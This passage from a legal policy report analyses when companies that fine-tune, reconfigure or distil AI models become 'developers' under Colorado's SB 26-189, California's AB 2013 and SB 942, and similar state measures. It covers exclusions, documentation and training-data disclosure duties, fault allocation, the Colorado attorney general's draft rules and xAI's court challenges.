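Virginia's HB 2094, which the governor vetoed, and Connecticut's SB 2 also used the idea of a developer who intentionally and substantially modifies an AI system. The separate Colorado law that created the task force (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) used it too, and applied the phrase to automated decision systems as well. A classifier should not assume that the phrase means the same thing in every bill. Small differences in the definitions can change the result, such as whether the risk must be known or only foreseeable, whether the bill covers all AI systems or only high-risk ones, and whether it has a separate test for general-purpose models. If the risk must be known, for instance, the employer in case 1 might not be a developer.

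## Colorado's 2026 law: a change of use makes the developer

SB 26-189 keeps the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" but changes its meaning. Under the 2024 act, a modifier became a developer by creating a new risk of discrimination. Under SB 26-189, it becomes one by changing a system's purpose so that the system now influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing or similar matters. A company can determine whether it has made such a change without testing for bias, usually from contracts, settings and sales material.

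### From the working group to the act

The act began as a draft by Governor Polis's AI Policy Working Group. According to Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, the "KILO draft" shifted from prescribing how companies govern their AI toward disclosure, with notices to consumers, plain-language explanations, human review and record-keeping. Several details described in Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* reached the final act, including three-year record retention and a single combined notice for credit decisions that federal law already covers. Senator Rodriguez sponsored the new bill too. Its definitions of a developer and a modification did not change between introduction and signing.

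Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* notes that the new act drops the duty of reasonable care, along with the risk-management programs and impact assessments. It also drops the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general and the exemption for small deployers. The act applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Because the small-deployer exemption is gone, a small company can no longer lose it by training a tool on its own data.

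### The test in four steps

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines an intentional and substantial modification as a deliberate change to an automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially changes its "intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted use". Anyone who makes such a change is a developer if the technology then "becomes a covered ADMT".

1. Check the exemptions. The act treats insurers that are subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business. It exempts many health-care organizations, except when they make employment decisions, and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. Advertising, content moderation and fraud prevention are not consequential decisions.
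2. Identify a deliberate change to the technology. A new brochure for the same software is not one.
3. Compare the system's use before and after the change.
4. Decide whether the system now materially influences a consequential decision. Its output must be more than a minor factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Clerical uses don't count.

Suppose a software company takes a general chatbot, writes standing instructions for assessing borrowers, connects it to a bank's loan applications and sells the bank the result. The company has not changed the weights, but it has changed the configured use from answering questions to scoring loan applicants, so it is a developer. It could argue that instructions do not change the technology itself, but that argument is difficult to make because the act's definition of a material update lists "associated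 software, model parameters, default settings" as parts of a covered ADMT that an update may alter.

Suppose the vendor of a loan-scoring tool spends $10 million retraining it on new data. The tool still scores loans, so the vendor has not made an intentional and substantial modification. It has probably made a material update, a new version that the developer knows or should know is likely to materially affect the tool's outputs or performance in its intended use. The vendor must notify its customers, but the retraining does not change its status as a developer.

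The use test is easier to apply than the 2024 test, but it does not cover harmful changes that leave a tool's use the same. If a bank retrains a purchased loan-scoring tool on records that reflect past discrimination, the bank does not become a developer, though it probably would have under the 2024 act. The vendor's documentation no longer matches the bank's tool after the retraining, and neither the bank nor the vendor has to correct it.

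Besides the modification test, the act has a broader definition of a developer, which includes anyone who "develops, offers, sells, leases, licenses" or otherwise makes commercially available a covered ADMT. A firm that buys a hiring tool, retrains it and resells it is therefore a developer even if the tool's use hasn't changed. The modification test matters most for someone who changes a system without selling one, such as a consultant who reconfigures a client's chatbot to rank prospective tenants.

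### Who is not a developer

A company that develops and uses an ADMT internally is not a developer, as long as it does not make the system available to another person for use in a consequential decision. Internal purposes include work by affiliates, so a parent company can apparently share a tool with its subsidiaries. A similar exclusion covers research that does not use the system in a consequential decision.

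An earlier developer that made an ADMT commercially available stops being a developer when an unaffiliated person modifies it in a way that changes its use. In Colorado, a few lines of instructions can be enough to shift developer status in this way, whereas SB 1047 required very expensive fine-tuning.

The maker of a component is a developer if it designed, marketed or configured the component for use in a covered ADMT. The law excludes a maker if somebody else built the component into a covered ADMT without the maker's "actual knowledge". This standard is generous, because the exclusion applies even if the maker should have guessed the use. It also gives the maker a reason not to ask customers what they are building. A company that sells access to a general model will often not need the exclusion, because it never designed or marketed the model for use in a covered ADMT. But if its engineers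 help a bank build a loan-scoring product, the company knows about the use and has arguably helped configure the model for it.

The act also excludes technology that converses with consumers to give them information, recommendations or other content, if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. A provider that forbids lending decisions in its terms but advertises loan screening on its website cannot rely on this exclusion. A lender that configures a chatbot to score borrowers also loses the exclusion for its own version, regardless of the provider's policy.

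A separate exclusion covers tools that an individual uses solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A chatbot that summarizes loan files is therefore outside the act, but instructing it to end each summary with a recommendation could bring it under the act.

If a manager pastes résumés into a chatbot and follows its ranking, the employer is a deployer, even though the manager hasn't modified the chatbot. The chatbot's provider has no disclosure duties for that use unless it marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the chatbot for that purpose.

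### Gaps in the text

The exclusions can combine to leave a covered ADMT with no developer. Suppose a landlord buys a customer-service chatbot and reconfigures it to score rental applicants for its own buildings. The original developer is excluded because an unaffiliated buyer changed the use, and the landlord is excluded because it uses the system internally.

This may be partly deliberate, since a company hardly needs to write documentation for itself. But the landlord may know little about the underlying model's limitations, and the original developer, which does know, has no duty to disclose them. The landlord must still give applicants the notices and explanations required of a deployer, and anyone who reviews a rejection must have enough information to understand the system's material limitations. The landlord will have to learn about those limitations by testing the system or asking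 the original developer for help.

The lack of a developer also affects what a rejected applicant can learn. On request, a deployer must identify the system, its version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, but only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". Under a literal reading, a landlord with no developer could withhold all of this, even though it knows exactly which records it connected to the system. It would be more sensible for a court to read the phrase as excusing a deployer only from disclosing what it does not know.

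Another gap arises when a system moves from one kind of consequential decision to another. A firm that adapts a hiring tool to screen tenants has materially changed the use, but the tool was already a covered ADMT, so it does not "become" one. The hiring tool's vendor is excluded because of the new use. If the firm sells the adapted tool, it is still a developer under the broader definition. A consultant that adapts the tool for a client's internal use has a better argument that it is not a developer. The attorney general could reply that the consultant has developed a covered ADMT for the new purpose, and that seems the better reading.

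The exclusion for earlier developers is also too broad as written, because it applies to the person rather than the modified copy. Read literally, it could free a vendor from its duties to every other customer when one customer changes the use. The legislature cannot have wanted that, and a court would almost certainly limit the exclusion to the copy that the customer changed.

### Documents, notices and records

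| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for deployers | Intended uses and known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review | None |
| Notice of changes to deployers | Material updates, intentional and substantial modifications, and changes to intended use, limitations or risk mitigation | None |
| Records | Version identifiers, changelogs, documentation and update notices | Whatever is reasonably necessary to show compliance, which may include version identifiers and changelogs |
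| Retention | At least three years from the record's creation | At least three years from the decision |

A developer must also give deployers the information they reasonably need to explain adverse decisions, and must tell them if it withholds anything. It must send notice of a change within a "reasonable time". Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that it has published them.

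The act requires a description of training data only "to the extent known", which helps modifiers because many original developers do not disclose what they trained on. A modifier should still give each fine-tuned version its own identifier and record it with the original model's identifier. If an applicant complains about a ranking two years later, the original model's identifier alone will not show which fine-tuned version produced it.

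The attorney general's office had asked how to divide responsibilities when deployers rely on other companies' tools, according to Ogletree Deakins. In the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) of 11 August, the office proposed a new category, the "midstream developer", for a company that builds a covered ADMT into its own covered ADMT product and supplies that product to another developer or a deployer. A midstream developer would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the documentation for every covered ADMT it used as a component and pass it on to its customers.

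The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other companies' large language models and sells it to customers who add their own data. Many modifiers fit that description. But a general language model is not usually a covered ADMT by itself, and its provider is often not a developer under the act, so the application company may have no documentation to obtain. The company in the example has to collect documents only "to the extent possible", which allows for this. A modifier should still ask the provider for documentation and keep the reply.

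Under the August draft, a developer that withheld required information would also have to state its legal authority for doing so. If it withheld the information to protect a trade secret, it would still have to provide enough to satisfy the act without revealing the secret.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A violation is a deceptive trade practice, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Through 2029, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

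### Who pays for discrimination

The act has no duty of care, but it divides responsibility in lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. If a covered ADMT materially influenced an unlawful decision, the court must assign each deployer and developer its share of the fault. For example, if a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%, their shares are $70,000 and $30,000. Existing law determines whether the applicant could collect the full amount from either one, because the act neither creates nor removes that right.

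This gives courts a way to handle bias that comes partly from an original model and partly from a modifier's data. If both firms are developers and the deployer used the system as both intended, each can be liable for a share. But a developer is liable under this part of the act only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". When a modifier turns a general model into a loan-scoring tool, the original developer will usually not be liable under this part, even if much of the bias came from its model.

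Because the list ends in "or", a vendor cannot protect itself by banning a use in its contract alone. If its advertisements promote the tool for layoffs, it can still be liable for that use. A careful modifier will keep its contract, manual, settings and sales material consistent.

The act voids contract terms that would make someone else pay the damages for a developer's or deployer's own part in unlawful discrimination. A vendor that sells a biased hiring tool therefore cannot use its bargaining power to make the employer cover the vendor's share. However, a deployer's promise to reimburse the developer can stand if the developer complied with its documentation duties and the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not provided for. Developers and deployers can still buy insurance.

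### The employer in case 1, again

The employer's ranking tool is almost certainly a covered ADMT, since the act mentions ranking as a way to affect a decision's outcome. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers to expect coverage for any tool that ranks or scores people. A manager's final say does not prevent coverage if the ranking affects whom the manager picks.

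An employer that has a general model tuned on its hiring records and uses it to rank applicants has changed the model's use and turned it into a covered ADMT. That would make the employer a developer, but the exclusion for internal use applies because it uses the tool only for its own hiring. One could argue that the employer cannot use the exclusion because the provider ran the training, so the employer did not "develop" the tool. Losing the exclusion would make very little difference, because a developer's main duties are to supply documents and notices to deployers, and the employer is the only deployer.

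The employer is therefore only a deployer. It must give the notices and explanations required of deployers, help applicants correct wrong data, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. A company with 45 employees has the same duties whether it tunes the tool or buys a standard one.

| Employer's position | 2024 act, own use | 2026 act, own use | 2026 act, tool also sold |
|---|---|---|---|
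| Status | Deployer and very probably developer | Deployer | Deployer and developer |
| Duty of care specific to AI | Yes | No | No |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No | No |
| Notices and explanations to its own applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation and notice of changes for buyers | No | No | Yes |

The hiring records may be just as biased as before. If the ranking discriminates unlawfully, a rejected applicant can sue under existing law, and the employer would probably bear most of the fault because it chose the data. The act no longer requires an assessment, but testing the tool before using it is still sensible.

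If the provider advertised fine-tuning for recruitment, it is a developer and owes the employer documentation. If it sold a general tuning service and the employer decided to use it for hiring, the provider can argue that an unaffiliated customer changed the model's use. That argument is weaker if the provider's staff saw what the data was for and helped set up the ranking.

If the employer licenses the tuned tool to another company in its industry, it can no longer rely on the exclusion for internal use and becomes a developer. It must explain that the tool is for ranking job applicants, describe the hiring records and whatever it knows about the original model's data, and disclose known limitations, such as that the tool was trained on a single company's past choices and may not suit another company's jobs. If the employer retrains the tool on another year of records, it will probably have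 to notify the other company of a material update.

If the buyer's ranking discriminates unlawfully, the employer may have to pay its share of the damages, and it cannot use the license to make the buyer pay that share. If the buyer instead uses the tool to choose whom to lay off, the employer has a good defense, provided nothing in its manual, settings or advertising supported that use. The employer should check its contract with the provider before selling anything, since the provider holds the weights and may prohibit resale.

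The consultancy in case 2 is a developer if it sells its model for screening tenants, for example, but not if it sells the model for drafting contracts. The same distinction applies to the software company in case 3 and the start-up in case 4.

### The attorney general's rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on explanations of adverse decisions and on consumer rights. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists an informal comment period ending on 13 July and a first draft on 11 August. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the hearing took place on 26 October. The attorney general does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December.

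How the rules interpret "materially influence" matters greatly to modifiers because that phrase determines whether a changed system has become a covered ADMT. The August draft offered two standards, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The October draft chose the one supported by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, according to the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

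The October draft also presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned an individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. The Chamber opposes the presumption, and Crenshaw argues that it confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer may reach the same conclusion as a tool for separate reasons. That is true, but it is very hard for an applicant to prove what a manager was thinking, while the employer can keep a record of how the manager decided. Placing the burden on the employer is therefore defensible, though the presumption will cover some tools that made no difference to the decision.

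The Chamber also wants the rules to exclude tools that only apply fixed criteria set by people, such as a minimum credit score. That exclusion would make it easier for a modifier to add a simple cutoff to a product without becoming a developer. But a cutoff alone can decide a person's application, and the act's definition of material influence includes "constraining" a decision.

The October draft requires deployers to name the sources of personal data and presumes that they know which sources their vendors used. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for companies with many suppliers and proposes disclosure by category. If the rule survives, deployers will need modifiers to give them more detailed information about the data used in the modifiers' products. The rule would also make it harder for the landlord with no developer to claim it had nothing to disclose.

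Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained at the October hearing about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. The Chamber objects that this informal promise does not bind the office, and wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published.

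The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the draft a positive step but said deployers could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

The attorney general's authority to make the rule on midstream developers is also in some doubt. The act brought certain sections into force on signature so that rulemaking could start early. One of them, section 6-1-1706(6), covers adding parties to a lawsuit. The general rulemaking power is in 6-1-1706(5), which does not take effect until 1 January, so the drafters may have cited the wrong subsection. The draft rules also rely on the attorney general's power under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act and on the 2024 act's rulemaking section, either of which may be enough.

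### xAI's lawsuit and the start date

xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 act, before the legislature replaced it. On 8 October the case was still going on and enforcement was suspended, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Arguments against the parts of the 2024 act that the legislature has since dropped may not carry over to the new one.

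The new act's effective-date section does not list the repeal of the 2024 act among the provisions that took effect on signature. Read literally, this postpones the repeal to 1 January 2027, so the old duties began on 30 June 2026 and last until the end of the year. Lawyers generally describe the 2024 act as replaced before it took effect, but on the literal reading the suspension may have mattered more than it seems. A company worried about the second half of 2026 may want to ask a lawyer whether the suspension covers it.

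The signed act applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Polk describes that start date as depending on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, but the act contains no such condition, and Zweifel-Keegan still gave the same date as the deadline on 20 November. Unless a court or the legislature intervenes, a modifier that sells a covered ADMT should have its documentation ready by 1 January, even if the rules are late.

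## Fine-tuning under California's training-data law and other state measures

Under another California law, AB 2013, a $20,000 fine-tune can easily make a company a developer. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. It has no threshold for compute, cost or revenue, and its definitions mention fine-tuning. The duty is much lighter than those in the other laws, since a developer only has to post this information on its website.

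### Who is a developer

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) defines a developer as a person, company or public agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system or service for public use. A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update to the system or service that "materially changes its functionality or performance, including the results of retraining ...". SB 53 uses a similar phrase but does not define it.

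On the most natural reading, fine-tuning counts only if it makes a material difference, regardless of how much computing power it uses. Perplexity's R1 1776 would very likely qualify, because it answers questions that the original model refused. Fine-tuning a model to write dates in a different format probably would not.

The phrase "other update" in AB 2013 is broad enough to include new tools or instructions. A company that builds a product around somebody else's model has arguably also designed its own service. AB 2013 defines training to include testing and validating, so if the company tried its instructions on 500 sample questions, it may have to describe those questions even if it did no training itself. A fine-tuner has to describe its test data as well as its training examples.

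Industry groups including TechNet complained that this definition "effectively captures all data, regardless of risk level", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). They wanted the bill to cover only high-risk systems. The legislature instead limited it to generative AI and kept the broad definition of training.

The June 2024 version covered anyone who modified a system "for use by a third party for free or for a fee". The final law refers instead to members of the public, a group that excludes the developer's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff. The exclusion of affiliates suggests that an unaffiliated business counts as a member of the public. Haas (2025), a California litigator, takes the same view of a business that buys a system in *Scouting the battlefield*. But the duty to publish applies only when a system is "made publicly available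 to Californians". A modifier that sells to any business willing to pay is therefore covered, while one that builds a model for a single client has a fair argument that it is not.

AB 2013 exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defense systems available only to a federal entity. Free and open-weight models have no exemption.

### What a fine-tuner must publish

A developer has to post its documentation before it releases a system or a substantial modification. The law lists twelve topics for the data summary. The table shows how the consultancy in case 2 might cover them, assuming it tuned its model to draft contracts.

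| Required information | The consultancy's possible answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Contracts attached to public companies' securities filings |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Teaches the model the structure and wording of commercial contracts |
| Number of data points | 100,000 to 500,000 contracts |
| Types of data points | English text, labeled by type of contract |
| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some contracts may be protected by copyright |
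| Purchased or licensed | Neither |
| Personal information | Yes, names and job titles of people who signed |
| Aggregate consumer information | No |
| Cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Removal of duplicates, so that common forms do not dominate |
| Period of collection | 2015 to 2026, now complete |
| Date of first use | March 2026 |
| Synthetic data | Yes, model-written summaries used as practice instructions |

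This probably takes a few hours if the consultancy kept good records. The law also applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, so a company may have to reconstruct what it did several years ago. The law firm Mintz (2026) considers record-keeping throughout development and evaluation the minimum.

### Whether the original developer's data counts

AB 2013 first requires documentation about the data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests that a modifier needs to describe only its own data. But the summary must cover datasets "used in the development of" the system, without the words "by the developer", so it could also include the original developer's data. Haas noticed this inconsistency but discusses it mainly in connection with earlier versions of a model and synthetic data. The two readings differ much more for a modifier, because the consultancy may have trained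 on a few billion tokens while the original developer probably used trillions.

The narrower reading is better because the summary is part of the documentation and should not extend to data the documentation does not concern. The original developer must also publish its own documentation if it offers its model to Californians, so a reader can usually find both descriptions. *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), the law firm Weil's template for complying with AB 2013, takes this approach. In it, companies that have "fine-tuned, distilled or otherwise modified" an existing model describe their own training content, and an optional line names the underlying model and its developer.

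The argument for the wider reading is that a modifier's page may otherwise reveal very little. The Senate committee expected disclosure to help people find biases and copyright problems, and in a lightly tuned model, most of these come from the original data. If the original developer has posted nothing, the public cannot learn about that data from either company. Haas expects most courts to require more disclosure where the wording is ambiguous, because the legislature supported transparency.

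A modifier often cannot find out what data the original developer used. The June 2024 version of the bill would have allowed summaries for systems released before 2025 to rely on information reasonably available to the developer, but the final law has no such clause. The safest course is to name the original model and version, link to its developer's disclosure if there is one, and explain that the modifier took no part in the original training and has not checked the data used in it. The modifier should not state flatly that "the system" contains no personal information or copyrighted work, because it can say this only about its own data.

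A modifier has less excuse for not knowing what is in data it chose itself. A data set downloaded from a public website may contain copied books or people's medical details, but the modifier can at least examine a sample before answering.

### What companies have published

The best-known disclosures come from companies that train their own models. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures as early examples that other developers will probably follow. OpenAI wrote a short narrative, while Anthropic followed the statute's list. The business news site PYMNTS found that neither company identified specific datasets or named sources. Both used broad categories such as public information, partner data, user data and synthetic data.

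These are poor examples for a modifier to copy. OpenAI can group thousands of sources into a few categories and still give a roughly accurate description. If the consultancy used one collection of contracts, calling it "publicly available information" would leave out nearly everything a reader might want to know. A court might still accept that description, since AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary.

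QuillBot, which makes writing software, has a page called *AI Models and Training Data*. The page answers plain questions about the kinds and quantity of data, how the company acquired it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. This format would suit a smaller company. A company that modifies an existing model could also use it, adding a question about which model it started from.

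### Enforcement and xAI's challenge

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. According to legislative analysis cited by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, both public officials and private parties can enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff would have to show harm as that law requires, which may be difficult if the only violation is a missing web page. Haas reports that the California Chamber of Commerce unsuccessfully asked the legislature to rule out private lawsuits.

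xAI, which also sued over Colorado's 2024 act, argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak about how it builds its Grok models. It also argues that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's training-data law against xAI on 4 March 2026. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but a preliminary injunction normally requires a company to show that it is likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails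 to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to the newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because AB 2013 requires documentation "including, but not limited to" its twelve topics. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that supports California and argues that the law informs users and does not appear to unduly burden xAI's speech.

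Modifiers should keep their disclosures posted while the appeal is pending. The appeal concerns temporary relief for xAI, so even if xAI wins, the order may not protect anyone else. A modifier whose whole advantage is one unusual data set could in some ways bring a stronger case, because it can name the secret it fears losing, which xAI did not do. California could still respond that a general description of the data need not reveal the secret.

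### The four cases under AB 2013

| Case | Developer under AB 2013? | Data to describe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer | Probably not | None while the tool stays in-house |
| 2. Consultancy | Yes, if it offers the model generally | Its fine-tuning and test data |
| 3. Software company | Yes, if it releases the model to the public | Tasks, tests, human ratings and probably the model's own attempts |
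| 4. Start-up | Yes, if it releases the model to the public | The outputs it collected, its questions and its test data |

The consultancy has a clear duty here if its fine-tuning materially improves the model's contracts, although it very probably has none under SB 53.

The software company's reinforcement learning counts whether or not it is fine-tuning, because the definition covers any update that materially changes performance, as one costing about $104 million probably would. Deciding what counts as a dataset is harder. The tasks and human ratings are plainly datasets. The model's attempts are also training data in the ordinary sense, though the company may have discarded most of them. The company can give an estimated range for the number of attempts and explain that the model generated them during training.

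The start-up is a developer because it produced its own model, whether or not distillation counts as a modification. It should disclose that it used synthetic data. AB 2013 defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics, and the start-up could argue that another model's answers to its questions do not meet this definition. Even if that argument succeeded, the start-up would still have to give the "sources or owners" of its datasets.

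Disclosing the source may be awkward, because providers of closed models often prohibit customers from using outputs to train competing models. The start-up might write only "outputs of third-party AI models", just as large developers name categories. A plaintiff could reply that the start-up knows the source. AB 2013 may therefore force the start-up to reveal the distillation, which does not count under the frontier laws.

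The law probably does not cover the employer, because its managers use the ranking tool and the public does not. The tool ranks applicants, but they do not use it. Haas expects that companies that obtain generative AI only for internal purposes, such as human resources, will not count as developers. Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024) similarly concludes that the law does not appear to apply to systems that are not publicly available.

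The answer could change if applicants used the tool themselves. If the employer put the tuned model on its careers page as a chatbot that interviewed them, the employer would probably have to describe its hiring records on its website. Haas thinks the courts will have to decide closer cases, such as an online form whose answers go to a model consumers never see.

### Other state measures

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is one of the few other state measures with a separate rule for modified models. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems produce. If a provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the markers working. A provider that learns a licensee has modified the system in a way that disables them must revoke the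 license within 96 hours.

SB 942 makes the original developer police the modifier, whereas AB 2013 puts a duty on the modifier itself. Revoking an open-weight model's license legally obliges the modifier to stop using the model, but the modifier still has the file.

| Measure | Operative words on modification | Who has the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | "including the results of retraining or fine tuning" | Modifier, for its own release | In force since 1 January 2026 |
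| California SB 942 | "modified a licensed GenAI system" so that it can no longer include the markers | Original developer, which must revoke the license | Signed in 2024; a 2025 law moved the start to 2 August 2026 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | "intentionally and substantially modifies" | Modifier, as a developer | Vetoed in March 2025 |

The table omits Texas's HB 149, in force since 1 January 2026, because the law has no separate rule for modifiers. It defines a developer as a person who develops an AI system provided in the state, so a modifier counts as a developer only if changing a system amounts to developing it.

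The dispute over whose computing power counts may well arise under Illinois's SB 315 too. A modifier would need to compare SB 315's definitions with SB 53's word for word before assuming that the same answer applies.
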